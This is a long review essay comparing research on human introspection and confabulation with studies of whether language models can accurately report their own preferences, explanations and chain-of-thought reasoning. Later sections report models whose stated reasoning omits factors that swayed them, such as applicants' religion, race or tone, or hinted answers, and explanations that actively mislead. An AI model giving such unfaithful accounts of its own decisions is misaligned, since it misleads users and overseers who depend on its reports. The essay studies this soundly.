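In a 1980 experiment, White asked participants how much they would like each of 32 fictitious people, given a few of each person's traits. Some participants reported how much the traits had influenced them right after each judgment, others a week later. White assumed that after a week participants would still have their causal theories but would have forgotten how they had made the judgments. The immediate reports were significantly more accurate for three of the traits. When White averaged across participants, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the difference disappeared.

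In 1981, Wright and Rip had 140 high-school students and parents rank 32 imaginary colleges. Each person then reported what had mattered to them and guessed what had mattered to the other members of their family. People were significantly more accurate about themselves. The relatives who guessed were much better informed than Nisbett and Bellows's observers, since they had lived with the person they were describing and had done the same task.

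Kraut and Lewis found a smaller advantage in 1982. The correlation between reported and actual influence was 0.42, but it fell to 0.15 after they controlled for uninvolved observers' answers. An outsider could therefore have guessed most of what people got right.

Other results supported Nisbett and Wilson. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women's views of what had affected their mood differed greatly from what the records showed, and observers gave almost the same wrong answers. Wilson and two co-authors later found much the same. But summing up two months of moods is much harder than explaining a judgment made a few seconds ago, so these studies may show the limits of memory more than those of introspection.

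MacCoun ran another version of White's task with 146 students, some of whom were observers who saw all of another student's ratings. The participants did better than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the conditions. Most groups had only 5 to 11 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Johansson and colleagues say that this line of research then stalled, and quote White's 1987 conclusion that Nisbett and Wilson's original proposal was untestable. White thought that accuracy was not simply related to introspective access, so even a perfect measure of accuracy could not show how people had arrived at their reports.

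### Working out attribute weights

Researchers work out a person's attribute weights (how much each feature counted) by looking for the values that best explain what the person chose. Suppose a woman is choosing between homes that differ only in size and kitchen quality, each scored from 0 to 1. A simple model of her choices is that she adds up the weighted scores and picks the home with the higher total:

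value of a home = (size weight × size) + (kitchen weight × kitchen quality)

She first chooses a home that scores 0.5 higher on size over one that scores 0.6 higher on its kitchen, so size must count at least 1.2 times as much as the kitchen (0.6 ÷ 0.5). She then chooses a home that scores 0.6 higher on its kitchen over one that scores 0.2 higher on size, so size must count at most 3 times as much (0.6 ÷ 0.2). Further choices narrow the range. People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers use software to find the weights that make the whole set of choices most likely.

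The next step is to compare these fitted weights with what the person says. Here is an invented example with four attributes:

| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reported weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 0.35. To get the correlation, subtract that average from every weight, multiply each fitted difference by the reported difference below it, and add up the results, which gives 0.25. Then divide by the square root of the two rows' summed squared differences multiplied together:

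correlation = 0.25 ÷ √(0.35 × 0.29) ≈ 0.78

This is a high correlation, but the woman is still wrong in a way that might matter to an estate agent. She says quiet matters more to her than the kitchen, but her choices show the opposite.

### One hundred choices

The best evidence that people know how much weight they give each factor comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, using a table that described both on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After making their choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Each study had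 about 240 participants after exclusions.

For the first home study and the film study, Morris and colleagues also recruited observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights. Only the observers earned more money for being accurate.

| Average correlation with fitted weights | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
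|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Participants who used more than one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers (approximate) | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |

Around half of the participants in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, seem to have relied on a single attribute. Most of them could name that attribute, which was enough for a perfect correlation. Leaving these participants out lowers the averages only slightly. Accuracy also stayed high when Morris and colleagues ignored attributes that participants said they had hardly used, so people were not scoring well just by knowing what they had disregarded.

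These results surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 people at a conference or on a mailing list for decision scientists, the average predicted correlation was 0.44. Only three people predicted one as high as 0.80, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average.

People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. They might have given equal weight to every attribute they used, or considered only which home was better on each one and not by how much. In the home studies, 35% and 36% of participants described their method completely correctly, and 47% did in the film study. Guessing would have been correct about 17% of the time. The specialists predicted this result almost exactly.

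Participants did better than observers who had both general knowledge and a complete record of the choices. This rules out the simplest versions of the idea that people only apply shared theories or observe their own behavior. But the fitted weights come entirely from the choices, so an observer who could do the calculations would have matched the weights perfectly. The result shows only that participants did better than ordinary people who read through 100 choices.

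Participants may also have had private information that did not come from introspection. Someone who had once been miserable in a small flat could guess that size had mattered to them. Morris and colleagues found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the participant. Both findings are only indirect evidence against this explanation, because two people from similar backgrounds can feel very differently about small flats.

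Alternatively, many participants may have adopted a rule early on, such as "take the bigger one", and later remembered it. That would be real self-knowledge, but Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know their own plans. Morris and colleagues had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, although not that they would have to report it. Nisbett and Wilson had said that alerting people in this way might make their reports accurate.

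The study therefore counts more against the popular view that people have little idea why they choose things than against what Nisbett and Wilson wrote. It also tested a favourable case, since all nine attributes were in plain view and each was a respectable reason for choosing a home or a film. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the options and did not ask about it, so a participant could have reported every weight correctly without knowing that order had swayed some choices. In the study of 11 biases, where the influences were less obvious and harder to justify, reports correlated with actual influence at only 0.3 to 0.45.

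Individual accuracy also varies widely around these averages, from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is measurement error, because each person's correlation is calculated from only nine attributes. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including how introspective people thought they were, reliably predicted accuracy.

### Models trained to hold known weights

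Researchers can give a language model new preferences and then ask about them, which nobody can do so precisely with a person. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini:

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat.
2. They gave each character random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.
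3. They fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further, on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training examples.
4. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute when choosing as that character.

The models' reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the new preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people usually want doesn't explain the accuracy. The models also couldn't have looked back at their choices, because they made none in the conversations where they reported the weights.

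Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped the models report preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to generate themselves, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

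Plunkett and colleagues suggest that the trained models are about as accurate as people, citing a best human correlation of about 0.80. Morris and colleagues' highest average was actually 0.86, but the human and model correlations are not directly comparable, because Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person, whereas Plunkett and colleagues combined the weights for all the characters. When Morris and colleagues analysed all their participants' weights together, the relationship was 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films, on a scale roughly comparable to a correlation. By that measure, the models were as accurate before practising reporting as people were about films, and as accurate after practising as people were about homes, though the people had no practice.

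It is also unclear whether an accurate report about Macbeth's preferences reflects self-knowledge. The model may have learned from the examples that Macbeth likes low ceilings, as it might learn a fact about anyone else, and used that fact both to choose and to answer the question. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. They suggest that training a model to choose in a certain way might, as a side effect, train it to describe itself as choosing that way.

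This side effect doesn't always occur. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau reported a similar experiment with five Qwen3 models of different sizes. All five learned to choose according to the new weights, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended weights and those fitted to their choices. But only the largest, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), began to report the new weights accurately. Two of the middle-sized models ended up giving reports that were negatively related to their choices.

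In the large model, accurate reports appeared long after accurate choices. Atkinson and colleagues compared copies of the model that they had saved at two points in a longer training run:

| | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later copy | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained either copy to report its weights. For much of its training, the model acted on preferences it could not describe, which is the situation Nisbett and Wilson thought people were usually in. The delay before its reports became accurate may depend on the model, since a large Gemma model also learned to give accurate reports, but without that delay.

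Atkinson and colleagues distinguish accuracy from grounding. A report is grounded if the process it describes caused the report. A model could store one set of information for making Macbeth's choices and a separate, matching description for answering questions about them. Its reports would then be accurate but not grounded, like those of a person whose causal theory happens to be right. They count a report as introspection only if it is both accurate and grounded. Their tests of the models' internal workings suggest that the accurate models were more likely to use the same components for choosing and for reporting.

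### Explanations from the model and from other models

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for numbers, but users mostly see explanations in ordinary language. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether these explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. They reported results for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

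A model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer for a real patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. They made one prediction without seeing the explanation and another after reading it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

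gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained useful information about its behaviour.

Mayne and colleagues then made an observer comparison by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer to the same question but belonged to a different family (a set of related models, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3).

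| Models explained | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every case, but another model's explanation provided about 88% to 95% of the same benefit. Another model could therefore supply most of what made the explanations useful, presumably by relying on general knowledge about, for example, the causes of heart disease. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this, but not the consistent advantage of models' own explanations.

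Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged access, saying that the explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's behaviour. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the other model had seen only one of the first model's answers, whereas Morris and colleagues' observers saw 100 choices. An outsider who had seen 100 of a model's diagnoses might have explained the next one better than the model did.

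A model can also gain this advantage just by stating its general views. Suppose one model generally treats age as the most important risk factor for heart disease and another gives more weight to chest pain. If each states those views, its explanation will fit its own future answers best, even if it doesn't know how it reached the answer it is explaining. Some models may also have benefited from seeing the reasoning they had written before answering, but that can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't write out such reasoning and still had a small advantage.

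Despite the average gains, some explanations were very poor. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of the predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading it. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. The smallest models had the highest rates, but the rate was still 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In a task about predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that the models often had trouble describing how they used relevant information, and were not mainly covering up prejudice.

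A model that answers the same question differently on two occasions cannot give an explanation that always predicts its behaviour, but this inconsistency explains only part of the problem. Mayne and colleagues estimated that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would have produced a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

### Do studies of models lack an observer?

In August 2026, a forum post claimed that research on introspection in language models had dropped Nisbett and Wilson's observer control. The claim was based on a survey of that forum's posts and is wrong about the wider field. Mayne and colleagues' comparison had appeared six months earlier, and others go back to 2024.

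That year, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses without producing them. According to Plunkett and colleagues, each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models could, which seemed to show privileged access. But a model could do this by silently working out its response and reporting the relevant feature, which would not give it access to the causes of that response.

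Later comparisons have been less favourable to models. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage when they trained two models on the same data about each other's behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Song and colleagues asked models to make judgments about language. The models' apparent advantage in reporting on themselves was largely due to similarity, since similar models could also predict each other well. Privileged access in models therefore remains disputed, and researchers who have found an advantage in explaining answers, such as Mayne and colleagues, have found a small one.

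The forum post's complaint is more justified for the experiments with known weights. In those by Plunkett and colleagues, the observers were the original models, which were given only the kind of decision each character faced and none of the choices, much like the observers in the job applicant study. An experiment closer to Morris and colleagues' design would show another model the 50 training choices for each character and ask it to estimate the weights. That observer could be hard to beat, because Plunkett and colleagues also used only 50 choices per character to calculate the weights the models were following.

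## Moral verdicts and the principles given for them

The homes and films in Morris and colleagues' studies differed only in ways that it is respectable to care about. Moral judgments may be harder to explain accurately, because people may be ashamed of the factor that swayed them or think it should not count. The survey with secretly reversed answers tested whether people knew what they had concluded, but they can know that without knowing what led them to it.

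### Bystanders who denied the effect of other people

Nisbett and Wilson describe a series of experiments that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1970. In one, people overheard what sounded like someone in another room having an epileptic seizure. The more people who could hear it, the less likely any one of them was to rush to help. Latané and Darley found the same pattern in many other settings.

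In each experiment they asked participants whether the presence of other people had influenced them. They asked "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and participants persistently said no. As with the stockings, some of these denials may have been true, but not all, because the presence of others did reduce helping.

Latané and Darley also described the experiments in detail to observers, who agreed that other people's presence would make no difference to their own behaviour or anyone else's. Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants and even observers may have been highly motivated to deny that something so trivial affects whether people help someone in distress. That motive seems more likely in the participants, who had their own conduct to defend, than in observers predicting what strangers would do. The observers probably just had a false causal theory, which the participants may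 have shared.

### Three principles about harm

To find out whether people can state the principles behind their verdicts, researchers first have to establish what those principles are. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did this with pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one respect. In one dilemma, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, which slows it and saves five people further down the track. Three other dilemmas each changed one detail and so tested one principle:

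- **Action:** harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but does nothing.
- **Intention:** harm used as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar onto a side track, which also happens to drop the man in front of it.
- **Contact:** harm caused by touching the victim is worse than harm caused without touching him. Frank pushes the man off the bridge.

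The researchers had 332 people rate how permissible each act or omission was. Average ratings followed the principles in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed people up to five pairs where their own ratings had followed a principle, reminded them which case they had judged more permissible, and asked them to justify the difference.

| What people wrote | Action | Intention | Contact |
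|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that could explain their verdicts | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit their verdicts | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Said they were unsure how to justify their verdicts | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Said there was no moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a mistake or relied on facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Some answers fell into more than one row. In the first row, 95% of the answers named the principle the pair was designed to test.

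People often could not name the intention principle. They named the contact principle more often, but some rejected it once they noticed it. One person wrote that they had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive".

The high rate for the action principle does not show that people had introspected, because they had both stories in front of them and could spot the difference as any reader could. Cushman and colleagues did not test whether observers would have done equally well, and they accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. The failures are more informative, because they occurred even though people could see both stories. About two-thirds of the answers about intention did not identify a difference that could explain the verdicts.

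Some of the apparent failures may have been accurate reports. The intention principle usually had a small effect, so some people who seemed to follow it may have rated two similar stories slightly differently by chance. They would have been right to say they saw no moral difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the principles remained after Cushman and colleagues controlled for the size of each pair's effect.

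Cushman and colleagues also checked whether people who blamed a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, or relied on facts not in the story might have been telling the truth. If so, such answers should have been equally common for all three principles. But people gave them for 9% of all the intention and contact pairs they judged, and for only 5% of the action pairs. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people confabulated some of these answers. However, if all the answers for the action pairs were honest, about half of those for the other two principles could have been honest too.

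### Moral dumbfounding

Moral dumbfounding means sticking to a moral verdict after someone has countered every reason given for it. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reported it in 2000 after interviewing 31 students at the University of Virginia. The best-known story they used is about Julie and Mark, a sister and brother at college who decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

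When students objected that someone might get hurt, the interviewer pointed out that nobody had been. The share who thought the siblings' behaviour was acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Many of the others eventually said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt took this as evidence that moral verdicts come from quick intuitions and that people mostly look for reasons afterwards.

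Admitting that you can't explain a verdict is not confabulation, because it gives no false account. The students may also have known that they were reacting to Julie and Mark being siblings. They just couldn't say why incest is wrong even when it harms nobody. Cushman and colleagues point out that the equivalent question in their own study would have been why a harmful act is worse than a harmful omission. They had asked only whether people could identify that difference as the basis of their verdicts.

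In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that most people do have reasons for condemning the siblings. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that sex would not damage the siblings' relationship averaged 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences averaged 20.

They then interviewed another 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer insisted to 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, but none of them changed their verdict. The average number of reasons the students gave fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They looked dumbfounded, but still none of the 21 believed that there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer asked about this inconsistency, most said that they had felt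 pressured or thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm. These students had kept quiet about what they believed, like someone who notices a swapped photograph but doesn't mention it.

In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues used a much stricter definition of dumbfounding. To count as dumbfounded, a student had to believe the siblings' act was harmless, think that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone, and still disapprove of the act. Fourteen students held both beliefs, and four of them had said the act was not acceptable. In interviews, one of the four said he had only been describing the prevailing norm, and two revised their answers when they saw the inconsistency. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53, or about 2%.

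This figure shows that few students lacked a reason for their verdict, but it doesn't show that their reasons produced the verdict. Royzman and colleagues allow that people may infer harm because they already think an act is wrong. Students who doubted that the relationship would be unharmed were more likely to disapprove, and this doubt predicted disapproval better than disgust did. But the researchers measured the doubt four weeks after the verdict, so the disapproval could have caused the doubt.

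### Principles used selectively

People may also accept a principle more readily when they like the verdict it supports. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested this by asking 88 students about killing one man to save 100 people. Half the students read about throwing "Chip Ellsworth III" in front of a trolley to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra, and the other half read about throwing "Tyrone Payton" to save members of the New York Philharmonic. The researchers expected students to assume that Chip was white and Tyrone was Black.

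The students rated the act and general principles, such as the claim that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberal students endorsed the sacrifice and the principles behind it more strongly when the victim was Chip. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared in a second study, which described an injured man thrown from an overcrowded lifeboat and varied only his name.

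In that study, Uhlmann and colleagues asked some participants whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been another race, and 92% said no. Many of them may have been right, since this group included conservatives and people who had not guessed the victim's race as the researchers intended. But race shifted liberals' answers on average, so at least some of the denials were probably wrong.

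Conservatives used principles selectively in a different case. Early in the Iraq War, the researchers asked 144 students about military attacks that killed civilians as a side effect. Conservatives were more willing to accept the deaths for a greater good when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

However, the principles may also have influenced some verdicts. When Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both trolley stories in turn, their answers to the two were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more accepting of both. Every student said that race should not count. That principle may therefore have been a cause of the second verdict, and a student who cited it would have been partly right, but would have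 left out why they found it convincing in the first place.

### Unstated factors in models' decisions

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that models justified answers that fitted social stereotypes without mentioning the stereotypes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* provides more recent evidence. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, decided on job, loan and university applications. The researchers made two versions of each application that were meant to differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender. An attribute counted as an unverbalized bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the models cited it in their reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

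The unverbalized biases shifted approval rates by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The gender biases all favoured women, and the racial or ethnic biases all favoured minorities. Some of these results resemble patterns found in people.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Both arguments appeal to sound lending principles, but the weight given to the debts changed with the applicant's religion. This is close to what Uhlmann and colleagues found, although a single pair could have differed by chance.

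The model's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed, but the model may have acknowledged religion's influence more often than that. It answered each version only once, so some decisions would have changed anyway. The reported significance level implies that about 350 of the 2,500 pairs had different decisions, with roughly 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 the majority one. Religion could have caused as few as about 90 of these changes, the difference between those two numbers. If all of the roughly 43 citations of religion were among those 90 cases, the model acknowledged its influence almost half the time. The rate was lower if religion caused more of the changes.

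Two Gemma 3 models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application used a formal tone, usually without citing the tone as a reason. A lender could state this as a rule and try to defend it, so the result resembles how people followed the intention principle without being able to name it. But the researchers did not show the models both versions of an application and ask them to explain the difference, as Cushman and colleagues did with people. The models might have done better with that help.

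In some of the hiring tests, only the applicant's name or pronouns changed. These cues are more like the position of a pair of stockings, because few people would give them as a reason for hiring someone. It is often unclear whether a model has detected such a cue, since it may do so without writing about it. GPT-4.1's reasoning mentioned one attribute related to race in 6% of responses to the original applications, compared with 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

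Grok's frequent mentions do not necessarily make its explanations more faithful. The researchers counted an attribute as cited even if the model dismissed it in its reasoning, and Grok sometimes described demographic details as irrelevant to a loan. If such a detail swayed the decision anyway, Grok's explanation would be a false denial, like those of some people who said that race had not affected their moral judgments. The method would still leave the bias off its list if Grok mentioned the detail often enough.

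### Decisions without explanations

Other recent experiments show that small details affect models' social and moral decisions, but do not examine the models' reasons. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured female candidates for jobs in Japan even when told to disregard names and gender. Removing the names almost eliminated the effect. The names resemble an unnoticed cue, except that the instruction had mentioned them.

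Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models 100 everyday dilemmas in which one option was better for the person described. The prompt either left out the person's race and gender, stated them, or included a logic puzzle from which the model had to work them out. Across 13 models, when a model had chosen the better option without this information, stating it led the model to choose the worse option in about 10% of cases, and adding the puzzle did so in about 15%.

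Shafiei and colleagues suggest that an explicit label makes the prompt look like a fairness test, so the model behaves more fairly. If so, the models apply a principle of fairness selectively. But the puzzle also made the task harder, and that difficulty explained most of the change in the smaller models that anyone can download. For the most advanced models, the label itself seemed to matter more. Either way, the shift came from the form of the prompt, which no one would give as a moral reason, so it also resembles an unnoticed cue.

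The principle that race and gender should not count isn't enough for a model to work out what it would have decided without them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* compared models' yes-or-no answers about people with their answers when the prompt omitted race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the two sets of answers differed by an average of 3.9 on a log-odds scale, or a factor of about 50 in the odds of a "yes". Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased the gap to 4.6, and asking how it would have answered without knowing them increased it to 9.2.

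The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, even though they moved individual answers further from the blinded ones. The models seem to have adjusted their answers for race and gender without information about how much these had affected each answer. Wilson and colleagues' students had the same difficulty after they were warned about anchors.

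## Thinking aloud compared with explaining afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choices after making them, as did people in most of the other human studies. A model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so the text is more like what people say when they think aloud while solving a problem. Psychologists have studied thinking aloud separately, and in their experiments it was more reliable than explaining afterwards.

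### Three levels of putting thoughts into words

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out the theory behind much of this research. They assume that people can directly report only what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to or have just attended to. Ericsson and Simon then distinguish three levels of report:

1. Speaking thoughts that are already in words, as when someone doing a sum in their head says the numbers out loud.
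2. Putting other thoughts into words, such as describing a mental picture.
3. Doing extra thinking to produce the report, for instance to work out reasons. Choi and Arguello (2026) give "Why did you do that?" as a question that often prompts this.

Only the third level, giving reasons, should change people's thinking much. Saying words already in your head adds almost nothing to the task. Describing a picture takes time, but you are still attending to the same picture. To give a reason, you may have to consider things you would otherwise have ignored, and these can affect what you do next.

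Even a perfect report at the first two levels would leave a lot out. Someone who adds 3 and 4 remembers the answer and has no steps to report. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 might report carrying a 3, getting 315 and then reaching 765, but not how they remembered that 7 times 5 is 35. Thinking aloud therefore reveals intermediate results, and Nisbett and Wilson agreed that people know those.

Experiments from before 1980 mostly fit the theory. In one by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer.

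Giving reasons had a larger effect. Gagné and Smith asked people to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs. People who had to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found that thinking of reasons silently reduced the number of moves just as much as saying them aloud, so the benefit didn't come from speaking.

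Explaining may also change how much each factor counts. Baranowski had clinical psychologists make two sets of judgments, and some of them explained the second set as they went. Those who explained took two or three times as long, and how they used the information changed more between the two sets than it did for psychologists who never explained. An explanation may therefore accurately describe how a person judges while explaining but be a poor guide to how they judge when nobody asks them to explain.

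### The think-aloud meta-analysis

Smagorinsky argued that putting thinking into speech changes it, bringing it to "a new level of articulation." Ericsson and Simon (1998) reply to this criticism in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*.

The main test of whether thinking aloud changes performance is a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best. It combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who verbalised during a task with people who did it silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the silent one would do better about 52% of the time. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports the other main result, that people performed better when researchers asked them for additional information, such as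 explanations of their thoughts.

Thinking aloud can affect particular people or tasks even when its average effect is near zero. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud, without being asked to explain anything, gained an average of 11 IQ points on a test of finding patterns in shapes. Younger adults did not benefit, nor did the older adults on three other tasks. The researchers suspected that speaking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

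Equal scores also don't prove that people reach their answers in the same way whether they think aloud or work silently. Newell and Simon provided better evidence that they do by comparing the steps people tried on logic problems, including those that led nowhere. Seven people thinking aloud and 64 working silently tried much the same steps about equally often.

### What people leave out when they think aloud

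Ericsson and Simon never claimed that these reports were complete. People tend to fall silent when a task gets difficult. With practice, some steps become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory. A thought may also vanish before the person can report it, because it immediately leads to the next one. Ericsson and Simon cite the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice to rely on a report for what it contains and not for what it omits.

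They use this to reinterpret Maier's two-cord puzzle. People who said the solution had come to them in a single step did not mention the moving cord, but everyone who described more than one step did. Perhaps the first group noticed the cord only briefly and forgot it as soon as they saw the solution. But the cord may have been the extra step the others described, in which case the pattern is weak evidence about memory.

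Ericsson and Simon reply more generally that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed did not question people in a way that would produce accurate memories. Some questions were about things that had never been in anyone's memory. Readers of the job applicant's file, for example, saw only one version, so they had no comparison to remember. In most of the studies, the questions came after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory, and people could easily give plausible answers to some questions without remembering anything. People were then likely to infer an answer, which puts their reports at the third level.

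This reply explains the errors but doesn't make everyday explanations more reliable. If people usually have to infer the answer to "why?", Nisbett and Wilson were right to be wary of what they say. Ericsson and Simon also admit that they can only speculate about what people in those studies had attended to, since the studies were not designed to find out. Thinking aloud could have helped explain the stocking choices. If a shopper had said "no worse than the last one" at each pair, that would have supported Newell and Shanks's suggestion that the shoppers compared the pairs in order, even if she never noticed that she favoured the right.

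When people state a rule before acting, they usually follow it. Dulany and O'Connell analysed an experiment in which people sorted cards and said on each trial what rule they were following. In all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. But stating the rule may have committed them to it, so the result doesn't show that they would have followed the same rule without saying it aloud.

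### Is a chain of thought like thinking aloud?

A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud because the model writes it during the task, usually to work on the problem rather than to explain its reasons. But people who work silently do about as well as people who think aloud, so their thinking evidently doesn't depend on speaking. A language model, by contrast, builds on the text it has already written, and often solves more problems as a result.

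Ericsson and Simon suggest that if verbalising changes someone's performance, that is a sign that verbalising requires information the person would not otherwise have used. Writing a chain of thought can change a model's performance, so by that test it is more like giving reasons for each move in the Tower of Hanoi than like thinking aloud. A closer comparison may be long multiplication on paper, where the written figures both record the calculation and make it possible.

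However, a model that is already likely to give a particular answer could generate reasoning to fit it, even though the reasoning comes before the answer. Similarly, a pupil who has looked up the answer in the back of the book can write out working that leads to it.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, found that writing out reasoning sometimes made models' answers worse, which was early evidence that the text affects the answer. They chose six kinds of task on which verbal thinking or deliberation hurts people's performance, and tested models with and without a chain of thought. In one task, the models saw 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed the same rules. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus fell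 from 70.7% to 62.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally accurate either way.

Reasoning also made models worse at recognising faces and slower to learn labels that broke a general rule. Results were mixed on the other three kinds of task. Liu and colleagues suggest, for example, that people choose badly among options with many features because they can't keep them all in mind, whereas a model can reread the list.

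These models are now old, and a similar drop in performance doesn't mean that people and models go wrong for the same reason. Most of the human experiments also required more than plain thinking aloud, such as looking for rules, describing a face or explaining why a label applied. This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory and is another reason to group chain of thought with tasks that require extra thinking.

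### Reasoning that never names the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that when a model's reasoning omits an influential hint, it may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They applied two other tests to cases where three small models had switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

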